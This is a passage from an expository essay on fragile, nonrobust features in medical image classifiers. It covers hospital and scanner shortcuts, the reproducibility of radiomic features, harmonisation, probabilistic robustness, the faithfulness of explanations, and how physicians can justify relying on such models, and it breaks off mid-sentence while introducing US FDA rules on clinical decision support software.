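Crawford and colleagues use the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit only a quirk of one network. To recognise them, they train four more copies of the network from different random starting points and compare the copies' predictions for the image before and after the perturbation. If the predictions barely change, the attack probably exploited a quirk of the original network. If they change about as much as they would between ordinary images of the two classes, the attack altered something that all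 the copies had learned from the data.

On CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks at a limit of 1/255 changed the copies' predictions by less than a tenth of that amount. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Apparently, exploiting a network's quirks takes smaller changes, and attacks that are allowed larger changes mostly manipulate real patterns. If scans behave like photographs, both kinds of attack still occur at 4/255, the limit Mouton and colleagues used for medical images.

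This method would count a real pattern as a quirk if only one of the five networks learned it. Crawford and colleagues also expect a continuum between quirks and data features. Still, quirks matter less for trust. A training method that makes networks less sensitive to small changes in their internal numbers cut the share at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but left the data features about as fragile as before.

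Some fragile features may be pieces of visible ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* distinguishes artefacts of the dataset from small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. It looked for such parts by training networks on photographs relabelled by the fixed rule, then testing them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. With nine classes of larger photographs, the networks scored 21.8% to 24.4%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. On CIFAR-10 they scored 11.1% to 14.3%, barely above the 10% for guessing.

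If the networks had learned only artefacts, they should have scored no better than chance. Some nonrobust features therefore overlap with visible ones, though the scores are low enough that many others could be artefacts. In a medical image, an overlapping feature might be the fine texture along the edge of a mass, which a radiologist sees only as part of the whole edge.

### Fragile does not mean irrelevant

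None of these accounts says whether a feature has anything to do with the disease. That is a separate question from whether a small change can reverse it, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Sign of the disease | Not a sign of the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | A dense mass with a ragged edge | A hospital's marker in the corner |
| Fragile | A faint texture that the disease causes | Faint grain from one type of scanner |

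The best-known evidence on the right-hand column comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

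A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The network's AUC was 0.815 on the Indiana images. It was also lower within each of the original hospitals, at 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the two hospitals apart.

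A network can easily learn to tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The letters that mark the patient's left or right side were an influential clue, but many other regions of the image also indicated the hospital, so covering the letters would not have removed the shortcut.

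To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from its own hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher at those two hospitals but not in Indiana. The researchers did not perturb the images, so nobody knows how much of the hospital signal was fragile.

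A model can also pick up facts about the patient that are neither signs of the disease nor traces of the scanner. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) reported that networks can recognise a patient's racial identity in medical images, even after heavy filtering. If a diagnosis is more common in one group in the training data, a model could use race as a shortcut. Surviving a filter does not make such a feature robust in the formal sense, but it shows that accidental changes to an image don't easily destroy every signal that people struggle to see.

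### Hospitals, scanners and stains in pathology

Pathology offers newer measurements, because laboratories can scan and stain the same tissue repeatedly. In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) compare their company's foundation model, also called HERO, with six others on PathoROB. This benchmark takes a small image of tissue and finds the images whose features are most similar. The score is higher when those images show the same kind of tissue but come from a different hospital. On slides with and without breast cancer metastases, scores ranged from 0.019 for Phikon-v2 to 0.836 for HERO. A model with a low score groups images more by hospital than by whether they show cancer.

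A second benchmark, PLISM, checks whether a model still places an image of the same tissue among the ten nearest matches after a change of scanner or stain. HERO succeeded 79.3% of the time after a change of scanner, 42.4% after a change of stain and 28.0% after both. Phikon-v2's rates were 6.4%, 3.0% and 0.3%. Since the tissue is the same, these failures must come from the equipment or the preparation. The ranking calls for some caution because the company ran the tests on its own model. A classifier built on features that contain traces of the hospital could use those traces, but it won't necessarily do so.

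These results also suggest that robustness to a change of hospital and robustness to an attack are different properties. On the metastasis slides, Virchow2 scored 0.806 and Prov-GigaPath 0.399, yet the noise pattern of Wang and colleagues reduced Virchow2's accuracy far more than Prov-GigaPath's. This comparison covers only two models, and this particular pattern may happen to work better against Virchow2.

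### What would identify a hidden sign of disease

The most direct test is to image the same patient on different equipment, as the PLISM dataset does with tissue. A feature that reflects the disease should keep roughly the same value, while one that reflects the scanner should change. Paired X-rays and CT scans are harder to collect because the additional scans expose patients to extra radiation.

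Researchers can also compare patients scanned on the same equipment and check whether the feature still separates the sick from the healthy. The rule that ranked patients by hospital scored 0.861 across two hospitals, but it would score 0.5 within either one because it would rank all patients there equally. If the training samples have equal disease rates at every site, as in the work of Zech and colleagues, recognising the site no longer helps predict disease.

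A feature can predict pneumonia at a new hospital without being a sign of the disease. If the new hospital and the original one both use portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients, traces of those machines will predict pneumonia at both. Even a feature that predicts the disease after every change of equipment might still reflect the patient's age, race or treatment. To count as a sign of the disease, a feature should also agree, among otherwise similar patients, with evidence that the scanner cannot influence, such as a biopsy or the later course of the illness.

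Nobody seems to have applied such tests to the nonrobust features that Mouton and colleagues found. One could run the relabelling experiment on scans from one hospital and test the new network at another with similar patients but different machines. If the network did well there, traces of the first hospital's equipment could not explain its accuracy. A score near chance would be harder to interpret, because a new scanner can also blur a faint sign of disease until the network no longer detects it.

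## Which ordinary changes to a scan alter the result?

Two scans of the same patient on the same day are never identical, because the patient's position and breathing change slightly and the detector noise is different each time. Scans from different hospitals may also differ in the scanner, the radiation dose, the slice thickness and the software that turns raw measurements into an image. Nobody chooses these changes to mislead a model, so the worst change an attacker could find is a poor guide to how often ordinary changes alter a prediction.

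The effects of ordinary changes to a scan are easiest to study in radiomic features. Each feature is computed by a fixed formula, so if its value differs between two scans of the same lesion, the cause must be the image or the outline drawn around the lesion, not the training of a network. Models can use many of these features. In *Baseline Radiomics as a Prognostic Tool for Clinical Benefit*, Moiseenko, Radulovic and colleagues (2025) computed 2,157 per chest CT to predict how lung cancer patients would fare on immunotherapy.

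### One texture feature by hand

Texture contrast measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. The software first sorts the pixel values into a small number of grey levels. It then goes through every pair of neighbours, including diagonal ones, and counts how often each combination of levels occurs. Contrast is the average squared difference between the two levels:

$$\text{contrast} = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(i-j)^2$$

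Here *P* is the share of pairs in which level *i* lies next to level *j*. *A Combined Method Of Fractal And GLCM Features* (2014) notes that an image of uniform grey has a contrast of 0.

The manual *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (2016) lists the pair counts for a tiny test image. One slice of the image contains only levels 1, 4 and 6, and has 110 pairs if each pair counts once in each direction.

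| Levels of the two neighbours | Pairs | Squared difference | Pairs × squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 34 | 9 | 306 |
| 1 and 6 | 12 | 25 | 300 |
| 4 and 6 | 22 | 4 | 88 |
| All | 110 | | 694 |

The contrast is 694 divided by 110, or 6.3. If a lower dose adds independent noise with a standard deviation of one grey level to every pixel, each of the two neighbours adds a variance of 1. The average squared difference then rises by 2, and the contrast becomes about 8.3, ignoring rounding to whole levels. Noise with a standard deviation of two grey levels adds 8 and more than doubles the contrast, although the tissue is the same.

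In the simulated scans of *A Stability Atlas for IBSI Radiomics Features Using Synthetic Digital Phantoms* (Yamamoto, 2026), the contrast of one texture rose from 0.26 without noise to 2.28 at a noise level of 25 and 8.27 at a level of 50. Doubling the noise level roughly quadrupled the increase, as expected from the arithmetic. Strong blur lowered the contrast to 0.16, because blur makes neighbouring values more alike.

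Rotating the image by a quarter turn leaves this feature unchanged, because the same pixels remain neighbours. At most other angles, the software calculates new pixel values by averaging old ones, which blurs the image slightly. Lossy compression discards fine detail but can also add faint block edges, so it could raise or lower the contrast.

### Measuring agreement between scans

To measure whether a feature keeps its value, researchers scan the same lesions under several conditions and usually compute an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. The values vary because the lesions differ, because a condition shifts all the values up or down, and because of leftover random disagreement. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from the lesions:

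$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{lesions}}}{V_{\text{lesions}} + V_{\text{conditions}} + V_{\text{rest}}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement. By a common convention, anything below 0.50 is poor and 0.90 or more is excellent.

If differences between lesions contribute a variance of 4 and random disagreement contributes 1, the ICC is 0.80. If a second scanner also shifts every value, adding a variance of 11, the ICC falls to 0.25, even though the lesions stay in almost the same order. Another version of the ICC ignores such shifts and would stay at 0.80. In Yamamoto's simulations, one texture feature scored 0.54 on the version that counts shifts and 0.98 on the version that ignores them, so a low ICC may reflect a regular shift that software could correct.

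The ICC also depends on how much the lesions differ from one another. If the variance between lesions were only 1, the same random disagreement would give an ICC of 0.50 instead of 0.80.

### Rice, sand and sponge in five scanners

Pozzi, D'Argenzio and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* that almost no radiomic model is in routine clinical use. One reason they give is that feature values depend on how the scan was made, and they cite two CT experiments that tested this directly.

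Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of radiomics among photon-counting detector CT and dual-energy CT systems*, built a test object from 28 materials, including rice, sand, wood and sponge. They scanned it in five CT systems from four manufacturers, twice at each of three doses, and computed 93 features.

| What changed between the scans | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing, repeated minutes later | 97.1% of features repeatable |
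| Radiation dose, same scanner | Mean ICC 0.945 |
| Scanner, same dose | Mean ICC 0.157 |

No feature reached an ICC of 0.90 between scanners, and 92.6% were below 0.50. The best-matched pair, a Siemens and a GE scanner, had an average ICC of about 0.51.

The ICC of 0.157 may exaggerate the problem. CT scanners share a scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000, and average brightness on that scale is a standard radiomic feature. Across materials as different as air and sand, average brightness should agree almost perfectly between scanners. Since no feature exceeded 0.90, the ICC was probably calculated from images that were more alike, perhaps slices of a single material, which makes low values more likely. A measure without this weakness still shows large differences between scanners. For a given material, only 6.5% of features had a standard deviation across the five scanners that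 was less than a tenth of their average.

The scanners also differed in how they separate X-ray energies and reconstruct the image, so the experiment cannot isolate one cause. The 97.1% is an upper estimate for patients, because they move as they breathe and the box of rice used in the test did not. Zhu, Dong and colleagues add that the variation might not matter clinically if the disease changes a feature by more than the scanner does.

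### Slice thickness in liver metastases

In the second experiment, reported in *Reproducibility of CT Radiomic Features within the Same Patient* (2019), Meyer, Ronald and colleagues studied 151 liver lesions in 78 patients. They produced 28 versions of each patient's CT, varying the dose, slice thickness and reconstruction settings. They called a feature reproducible if its values in one version almost exactly predicted those in another (an R² of at least 0.95).

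Only 12 of the 106 features (11%) were reproducible across every change. Slice thickness had the largest effect. When only thickness changed, 13 features were reproducible, so it accounted for nearly all the features that were not.

Thickness has this effect because each pixel in a thick slice averages over more tissue. A 5 mm slice averages over the same depth as four 1.25 mm slices, which halves independent noise and blurs small structures together. Larger differences in thickness should therefore change features more, and *Finding Reproducible and Prognostic Radiomic Features* confirmed this in liver metastases from colorectal cancer. Features from 5 mm and 2.5 mm slices agreed significantly less well with each other than either set did with features from 3.75 mm slices. Pozzi and colleagues also cite *Robustness of radiomics within photon-counting detector CT* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues,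 2025), which found no feature that withstood a change of thickness on a newer type of scanner.

### Studies with better agreement

Lowering the radiation dose does less damage. *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on CT radiomics reproducibility* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 94 patients with lung nodules who had two CT scans about five seconds apart on one scanner, the second at roughly a sixth of the dose. Agreement between the doses, measured by the concordance correlation, averaged 0.92 to 0.93, depending on the reconstruction method. Like the strict ICC, this measure penalises shifts. Shape and brightness features scored about 0.98 and texture features about 0.90. Features computed after a wavelet filter, which splits an image into coarse and fine detail, scored below 0.75.

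*Reproducibility of radiomic features in CT images of NSCLC patients* found that reconstruction settings had an effect in lung cancer patients, but scanner and tube voltage had no significant effect. The latter finding conflicts with the five-scanner study, but a nonsignificant difference is not evidence that the values agree.

Features were less reproducible in abdominal MRI than in the lung study. In *Assessment of Robustness of MRI Radiomic Features in Four Abdominal Organs*, Zhong, Xing and colleagues (2026) scanned 37 volunteers with standard and faster protocols, and with standard and neural-network reconstruction. With radiologist-corrected outlines, the average ICC against the standard scan was between 0.52 and 0.61. Part of the gap between the studies is probably because healthy livers and kidneys resemble one another more than nodules of different sizes and types do. The median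 variation across the four scans was moderate, between 10% and 17.5%.

### Where the lesion ends

A radiomic feature also depends on which pixels count as the lesion. *Reproducibility of radiomics for deciphering tumor phenotype with imaging* describes a lung tumour 10.7 mm across that lay near blood vessels. The outline on the repeat scan included part of the vessels, but the first outline did not. Removing this tumour from the analysis raised the agreement of one wavelet feature from 0.28 to 0.76. The agreement of average density stayed at 0.98.

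Outlining and image reconstruction affect different features. In *Impact of Reconstruction Algorithms on CT Radiomic Features of Pulmonary Tumors*, differences between readers were the largest source of variation for nine of 11 first-order features, which include measures of tumour brightness. For several texture features, the reconstruction method mattered more than the reader.

Automatic outlining would remove the differences between readers but introduce differences of its own. Zhong and colleagues compared a neural network's outlines with versions that radiologists had corrected. The outlines overlapped well (0.77 to 0.91, where 1 means identical), but the average ICC of the features was only 0.54 to 0.71. Outlines corrected by two radiologists gave average ICCs of 0.88 to 0.97.

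### Why standard formulas do not make values agree

Two programs can give different values for the same feature of the same image because their programmers defined the feature or prepared the image differently. To remove this source of disagreement, the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative had 25 teams run their own software on a small artificial image and compare results (Zwanenburg, Vallières and colleagues, 2020, *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative*). At first, for 77% of the features compared, fewer than three teams matched the most common value. After repeated corrections on this image and on a CT of a lung tumour, the initiative standardised 169 of 174 features.

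The teams then tested the result on scans of 51 patients with soft-tissue tumours. On CT, 166 features showed excellent agreement between programs. *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative* (Whybra, Zwanenburg and Andrearczyk, 2024) later extended the work to filtered images, where 458 of 486 features showed good agreement across nine teams.

In these tests every team received the same scans and outlines, so the high scores measure agreement between programs, not between scanners. Yamamoto's software reproduced all 482 of the initiative's reference values for the artificial image, yet the median ICC of its features was 0.13 across nine simulated ways of acquiring a scan. The acquisition typically accounted for 77% of a feature's variance and the texture for 12%. The simulated changes were deliberately harsh, and no real scanner or patient was involved. Still, a correct formula will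 compute a higher contrast when the image is noisier.

### What harmonisation can repair

Harmonisation adjusts feature values after the scan so that different scanners give comparable numbers. A widely used method, ComBat, came from genetics, where laboratories processed samples in batches that differed for technical reasons. Mali, Mohammadian Rad and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonizing CT scanner acquisition variability in an anthropomorphic phantom*, give its model of a feature value *y* for lesion *j* on scanner *i*:

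$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta X_{ij} + \gamma_i + \delta_i\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

The term α is the overall average, and β*X* covers known facts about the patient, such as age. The scanner adds a shift γ and stretches the remaining variation ε by a factor δ. ComBat estimates each scanner's shift and stretch, using information from all the features to make the estimates more stable, and then removes both effects.

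Suppose contrast averages 6 on scanner A with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 on scanner B with a standard deviation of 2. If scanner A is the reference, the method converts a lesion's contrast of 12 on scanner B to 7, because each value is one standard deviation above its scanner's average.

This correction works if the two scanners are used on similar lesions. If scanner B is in a cancer centre whose patients have coarser tumours, part of the difference between the scanners' images comes from disease, and the correction removes that part too. Including the tumour type in the correction would preserve it, but for a new patient the tumour type may be what the model has to predict.

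That problem affects the most encouraging result from Mali and colleagues. They scanned a printed model of an abdomen, with normal liver and three kinds of lesion, and reconstructed the images in eight ways. ComBat improved reproducibility by about 32% and the features' average AUC for telling the tissues apart by about 15%. But the researchers ran ComBat separately on each tissue, which requires knowing the tissue in advance. This shrinks the variation within each tissue and leaves the differences between tissues in place, so the AUC was likely to improve somewhat. They also trained a neural network to convert the images themselves to a common style, which improved reproducibility by 8% but slightly lowered the AUC.

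ComBat needs enough scans from a machine to estimate how that machine shifts and stretches feature values, so it cannot correct the first patient's scan on a new scanner. It also cannot restore detail that a thick slice has averaged away, or recover the original ranking of lesions after noise has changed it. Pozzi and colleagues warn that if researchers harmonise all their scans before setting some aside for testing, information from the test patients leaks into the model and inflates its apparent accuracy.

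A correction can also be based on the physics of noise. Noise adds a predictable amount to contrast, so Yamamoto measured the relation on artificial images and reversed it. The corrected values were typically within 4% of the noiseless ones when the noise level was known, and within about 11% when the software estimated it from the image. The software does not correct features that do not follow a simple curve, which seems sensible.

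### Random change in neural networks

A neural network may respond to noise differently than texture contrast does. Training can make it insensitive to a change, and a shift in its internal features matters only if it moves the final score across a cut-off. But its features have no published formula that could be used to calculate the effect. Even rotating a scan by 90 degrees, which doesn't affect texture contrast, may alter the network's output unless the training images included rotated copies.

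Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measure how often a network withstands random changes. For an image *x* with true label *y*, they define its probabilistic robustness as

$$R(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\left[\,f(x+\delta) = y\,\right],$$

where *f* is the network's prediction and δ a random change, drawn from a stated range. An attack asks whether any change in the range causes an error, while this measure asks what share of them do. The two can be far apart, as in the 2,500-pixel example, where random changes did no harm to the pixel average and chosen changes of the same size reversed it.

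Zhang and colleagues tested two standard convolutional networks, with 18 and 50 layers, on PathMNIST, the collection of small tissue images that Mouton and colleagues also used. The 18-layer network classified 90.68% of unaltered images correctly. The table gives the average probability of a correct answer after random changes of each kind.

| Random change | 18 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
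| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |
| Defocus | 66.03% | 72.32% |
| Brighter | 62.84% | 67.91% |
| Darker | 76.83% | 77.03% |
| Colour saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |

Under this definition, failures usually include images that the network already got wrong. The changes themselves therefore lowered the smaller network's accuracy by about 14 percentage points for colour saturation and about 50 for motion blur. The larger network was more accurate on unaltered images but hardly better under motion blur and no better under changes in saturation, so accuracy on unaltered images did not predict which network would withstand these changes.

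These percentages depend on how severe the random changes were. The ordinary network of Mouton and colleagues did far worse on corrupted images from the same collection, although differences in design and scoring may also contribute to the gap. Zhang and colleagues did not run adversarial attacks on their networks, so their experiment cannot show how much the worst case differs from the average case on real scans. Small tissue images are also a poor substitute for mammograms or chest CTs.

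The same average can also reflect very different risks. A figure of 66% could mean that every image survives about two thirds of the random changes, or that two thirds of the images always survive and the others never do. A physician needs to know which applies to their patient.

### Repeating the measurement as a check

One way to find out is to run the model on many repeat scans of the same patient. Suppose the patient's cancer scores average 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the hospital orders a biopsy at 0.50 or above. The cut-off is then 0.75 standard deviations below the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 23% of the scans would score too low for a biopsy. With an average of 0.70 and the same standard deviation, fewer than 1% would.

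The physician usually has only one score, so the patient's true average is uncertain. The difference between the scores of two scans has a standard deviation of 0.08 × √2, or about 0.11. If the first score is 0.56, the chance that the next falls below the cut-off of 0.50 is about 30%. Averaging four scans would halve the standard deviation from 0.08 to 0.04. For a patient whose true average is 0.56, the chance that the mean of four scores falls below the cut-off is about 7%.

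The hospital can estimate the standard deviation from a group of patients who each had two scans. For *n* patients with differences *d* between their two scores, it is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum d^2}{2n}} .$$

*Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics* describes one public collection of such pairs, RIDER Lung, which has same-day repeat CTs of 31 lung cancer patients. All its images have thin slices and a sharp reconstruction, which most clinical studies do not use, so a standard deviation estimated from it may not apply elsewhere.

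A hospital can approximate a repeat scan without exposing the patient to more radiation. If it keeps the raw data, it can reconstruct one scan in several ways, much as Meyer and colleagues did. Software can also add noise, rotate the image slightly or move the outline. These versions usually understate how much a real repeat scan would differ, because they all show the patient in the same position and during the same breath.

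A wide spread near the cut-off is a reason to rescan the patient or rely on other tests. A narrow spread is weaker evidence, because even a model that gave every patient a score of 0.56 would have no spread. Mali and colleagues note that a feature can be highly reproducible without helping to tell diseases apart. A network that recognises a hospital's marker will give the same answer on every scan from that hospital, whether or not it is correct.

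Fragile features can also pass the test. If each exposure in the 2,500-pixel example produced completely new grain, the pixel average would still give the same diagnosis on two exposures for about 95.5% of patients. The physician would see a stable, usually correct result based on a pattern nobody can interpret.

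## Why do fragile features make a clinical decision hard to justify?

If a physician recommends a biopsy, the patient may ask why, and so may a colleague or a court. Mouton and colleagues suggest that nonrobust features make this question harder to answer. For them, a model is trustworthy if a physician can reasonably rely on the mechanism behind its predictions. They think nonrobust features probably reduce this trust, but they did not test the claim. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

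1. A physician who acts on a diagnosis must be able to give reasons for it.
2. A reason must be something that a physician can check against this patient.
3. A nonrobust feature offers nothing to check.
4. A physician therefore cannot justify a decision that rests on one.

When a model predicts cancer because of a dense mass with a ragged edge, the radiologist can look for the mass, compare it with last year's scan and order another view. If the mass turns out to be a fold of skin, the prediction loses its support. If the model instead relies on the grain in the 2,500-pixel example, the radiologist can't do any of this. No textbook links the grain to cancer, and an invisible change can reverse it, so the scan looks the same whether the grain points to the right diagnosis or the wrong one.

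A physician can justify a decision with a measurement of something nobody can see. A high potassium level in a blood sample is a good reason to treat a patient because physiologists know how potassium affects the heart, laboratories check their machines against samples of known concentration, and a second blood sample should give a similar result. A nonrobust feature may also give a similar result when measured again, as the pixel average did, but it has no known link to the disease and no reference sample. If researchers supplied both, software could report the feature as a measurement and a physician could cite it. The third step of the argument therefore depends on what people currently know about a feature, and could become false for some features.

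### Can an explanation be both meaningful and faithful?

Explanation methods are meant to translate a model's features into something a physician can read, but Ilyas and colleagues do not expect any such explanation to be both meaningful and faithful while the model still relies on nonrobust features. They add that some methods produce tidier explanations by building in assumptions about what an explanation should look like, and that these methods hide predictive features that the model uses.

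In the 2,500-pixel example, the pixels can be arranged in a 50 by 50 square and given to a model that uses only the grain. For a typical patient with the disease, the pixels together supply about 8 units of evidence, measured in log-odds. Each pixel contributes 0.08 times its value, which averages 0.0032 with a standard deviation of 0.08. About 1,290 pixels count as evidence for disease and 1,210 as evidence against it. A faithful map of these contributions shows an even speckle over the whole image. The map for a typical healthy patient shows a similar speckle with the two counts swapped, and no physician could tell the two maps apart.

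If the software instead produced a map with one bright spot, 10 pixels wide and 10 high, the map would be easy to read but would misrepresent how the model works. On average, those 100 pixels supply 0.32 of the 8 units of evidence, or 4%. If the model ignored them in every scan, it would still be right in 97.5% of patients instead of 97.7%.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar spread of evidence in real images of handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while an adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose relation to the label fell below a certain strength.

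The explanation "The model added up 2,500 pixel values, and the total was positive" is faithful to the grain model and easy to understand, but it gives the physician nothing to look for in the scan. The claim by Ilyas and colleagues therefore holds only if "meaningful" refers to something a person can recognise in the image. That is a reasonable reading for radiology, where a physician has to compare the explanation with the scan.

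Ilyas and colleagues state the claim in their introduction and conclusion, but none of their experiments tests explanations. Their closest formal result is a theorem about gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the model's output, and simple saliency maps display it. For two classes of images whose pixel values follow bell curves, the theorem shows that the gradient is, in the worst case, closer to the difference between the classes' average images after adversarial training.

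In a two-pixel image of patients with the disease, suppose the first pixel averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. In healthy patients, the averages are -1 and -0.1. An ordinary classifier weights each pixel by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. Its gradient therefore emphasises the second pixel, although the average images differ ten times as much in the first. Adversarial training acts as if every pixel were noisier, which affects the second pixel most because it has less noise. In the formula from Ilyas and colleagues, a parameter λ falls as the adversary gets stronger. At a λ of 10, the weights become 0.84 and 0.73, and the angle between the gradient and the difference in averages shrinks from 79 to 35 degrees.

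However, a small angle does not make a map meaningful. In the 2,500-pixel example, all the pixels have the same noise and the same lean, so the grain model's gradient already matches the difference between the average images exactly, yet the map is useless to a physician. The theorem therefore only weakly supports the claim, and tests of actual explanations are needed to show whether the claim holds for real networks.

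### Justification by track record

Several authors reject the second step of the argument, that a reason must be something a physician can check against the individual patient. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) points out that physicians prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and that nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that the drugs worked was enough to justify prescribing them. London would judge diagnostic software the same way, by testing its accuracy for a defined use. *Believing in Black Boxes* (McCoy and colleagues, 2022) likewise argues that machine learning does not need to be explainable to count as evidence-based medicine.

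*Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) offers a more general theory, in which people may trust an opaque algorithm's result if a reliable process produced it. Signs of reliability include validation, a history of successful use, expert knowledge and robustness analysis, which in the philosophy of science usually means checking whether different models agree. Durán and Jongsma add that a reliable result does not by itself determine what a physician should do.

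Agreement between models is weak evidence for a clinical decision, because networks trained on similar scans may have learned the same nonrobust features. The noise pattern that caused errors in several pathology models is consistent with this.

Two other papers question post hoc explanations but recommend different remedies. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, doubt that such explanations can justify trusting a prediction about a single patient, and recommend thorough validation instead. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She concludes that developers should build interpretable models from the start. Rudin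 would consider reliance on an uninterpretable feature a defect in itself, while Ghassemi and colleagues would object mainly if validation showed that it caused harm.

A test's track record seems to be a strong reason to rely on it. A patient can understand "This test is right in 97.7% of patients like you", and a physician can check the figure against a published study. But it can be hard to know whether the patient is sufficiently like those in the study for the figure to apply.

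### When the record stops applying

A drug's record carries over from one hospital to another partly because manufacturers make every tablet to the same specification. A model's record may not carry over, because it also depends on the scanners, settings and patients that supplied the test images. Mouton and colleagues' ordinary networks lost most of their accuracy on corrupted images from the same collections, and Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model did worse in Indiana than it had at its own hospitals.

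The record also needs to cover the cases where a physician would most want it. Suppose a physician reads the visible sign in the 2,500-pixel example, and a separate model uses only the grain. The hospital then switches to the low-dose protocol, which doubles the noise in the grain but leaves the physician's accuracy at 90%.

| | Old protocol | Low-dose protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Model is correct | 97.7% | 84.1% |
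| Physician and model disagree | 11.8% | 22.7% |
| Model is correct when they disagree | 82.7% | 37.1% |

A physician who always deferred to the model when their diagnoses differed would usually be right under the old protocol, but wrong more often than not after the change. The physician might notice that the scans look grainier, but could not know that this affects the model's predictions, because nobody knows that the model relies on the grain. If the model relied on the mass with the ragged edge, the physician could at least see when noise or an overlapping organ obscured it.

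Monitoring can detect such a failure. If the hospital confirms the diagnoses of 100 patients and raises an alarm at seven or more errors, the alarm will almost certainly go off under the new protocol, but only about 1% of the time, by chance, under the old one. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a smaller drop in accuracy, from 97.7% to 95%, the hospital would need roughly 400 confirmed diagnoses at the same false alarm rate. Measuring how many cancers a screening model misses requires patients who have cancer. If 1% of patients do, the hospital must scan 10,000 people to include 100 with cancer, and some missed cancers will be discovered only months or years later.

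Other warning signs appear sooner. In the example, the physician and model disagree nearly twice as often under the new protocol. A few hundred scans would reveal this without any biopsies, but they would not show which of the two had become worse. Software could also measure the noise and flag the new protocol after one scan. But the hospital would need to know which changes affect the model, and a measure of noise would miss a change that reversed the grain's faint lean without making the image noisier.

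A track record can justify using a model with nonrobust features, as long as someone keeps checking the model under current conditions and separately reports how well it performs when physicians disagree with it. Models that use robust features need monitoring too, because a robust feature can be just as misleading, such as an easily visible marker that a hospital puts on its images.

### What radiologists say they want

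Mouton and colleagues say it is unclear whether physicians would prefer a more accurate model or one that is more interpretable and holds up better under distribution shift. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) addresses a closely related question with a 30-item questionnaire sent to 26 radiologists and 20 radiology residents at one university's hospitals.

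Of the 46 respondents, 42 said they could not trust a model without explainability. Yet most also said that a model without it could still have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. As criteria for evaluating a model, they ranked performance first, confidence second and the quality of explanations third. External validation, such as testing at several hospitals, was crucial to 78%, and prospective validation, which tests the model on new patients as they arrive, was crucial to 74%.

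These answers can be consistent, because a person can want reasons and still accept a good track record when reasons are unavailable. The questions were also hypothetical. Nobody had to choose between two real models or say how much accuracy they would give up for a better explanation.

86% of senior radiologists and 70% of residents said that a focus on relevant image features makes a model explainable. Slightly fewer chose heat maps (79% and 65%). Counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the model to give a different answer, were the least popular option at 33%. The preference for relevant features fits how radiologists justify their own diagnoses, since 44 of the 46 said they use important imaging features to explain a diagnosis to colleagues.

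However, the questionnaire gave radiomics as its example of relevant features. Many radiomic features are texture measurements that vary between scanners and that no radiologist can assess by eye. Some respondents may therefore have approved of "relevant features" without endorsing anything they could check themselves on a scan.

The senior group probably had only 14 members, so 86% is about 12 people. The same share chose standard radiological scoring systems, such as the BI-RADS categories for breast images, but none of the 20 residents did. Residents use these systems too, so such a complete split may reflect how the groups understood the question more than what they need.

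If a model contradicted their diagnosis, most respondents would look for more information before deciding, and 26 would study the model's explanation. Only three would refuse to trust the model at all. An unfaithful explanation could therefore do harm when the physician's diagnosis was correct, but trials with physicians are needed to find out whether it does. Half of the senior radiologists thought explanations help to uncover bias in a model, and half were unsure.

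### What US law requires

US law contains a condition much like the second step of the argument, but does not apply it to software that reads scans. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this exemption in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

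To qualify for the exemption, software must meet all four conditions, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, sets out in full:

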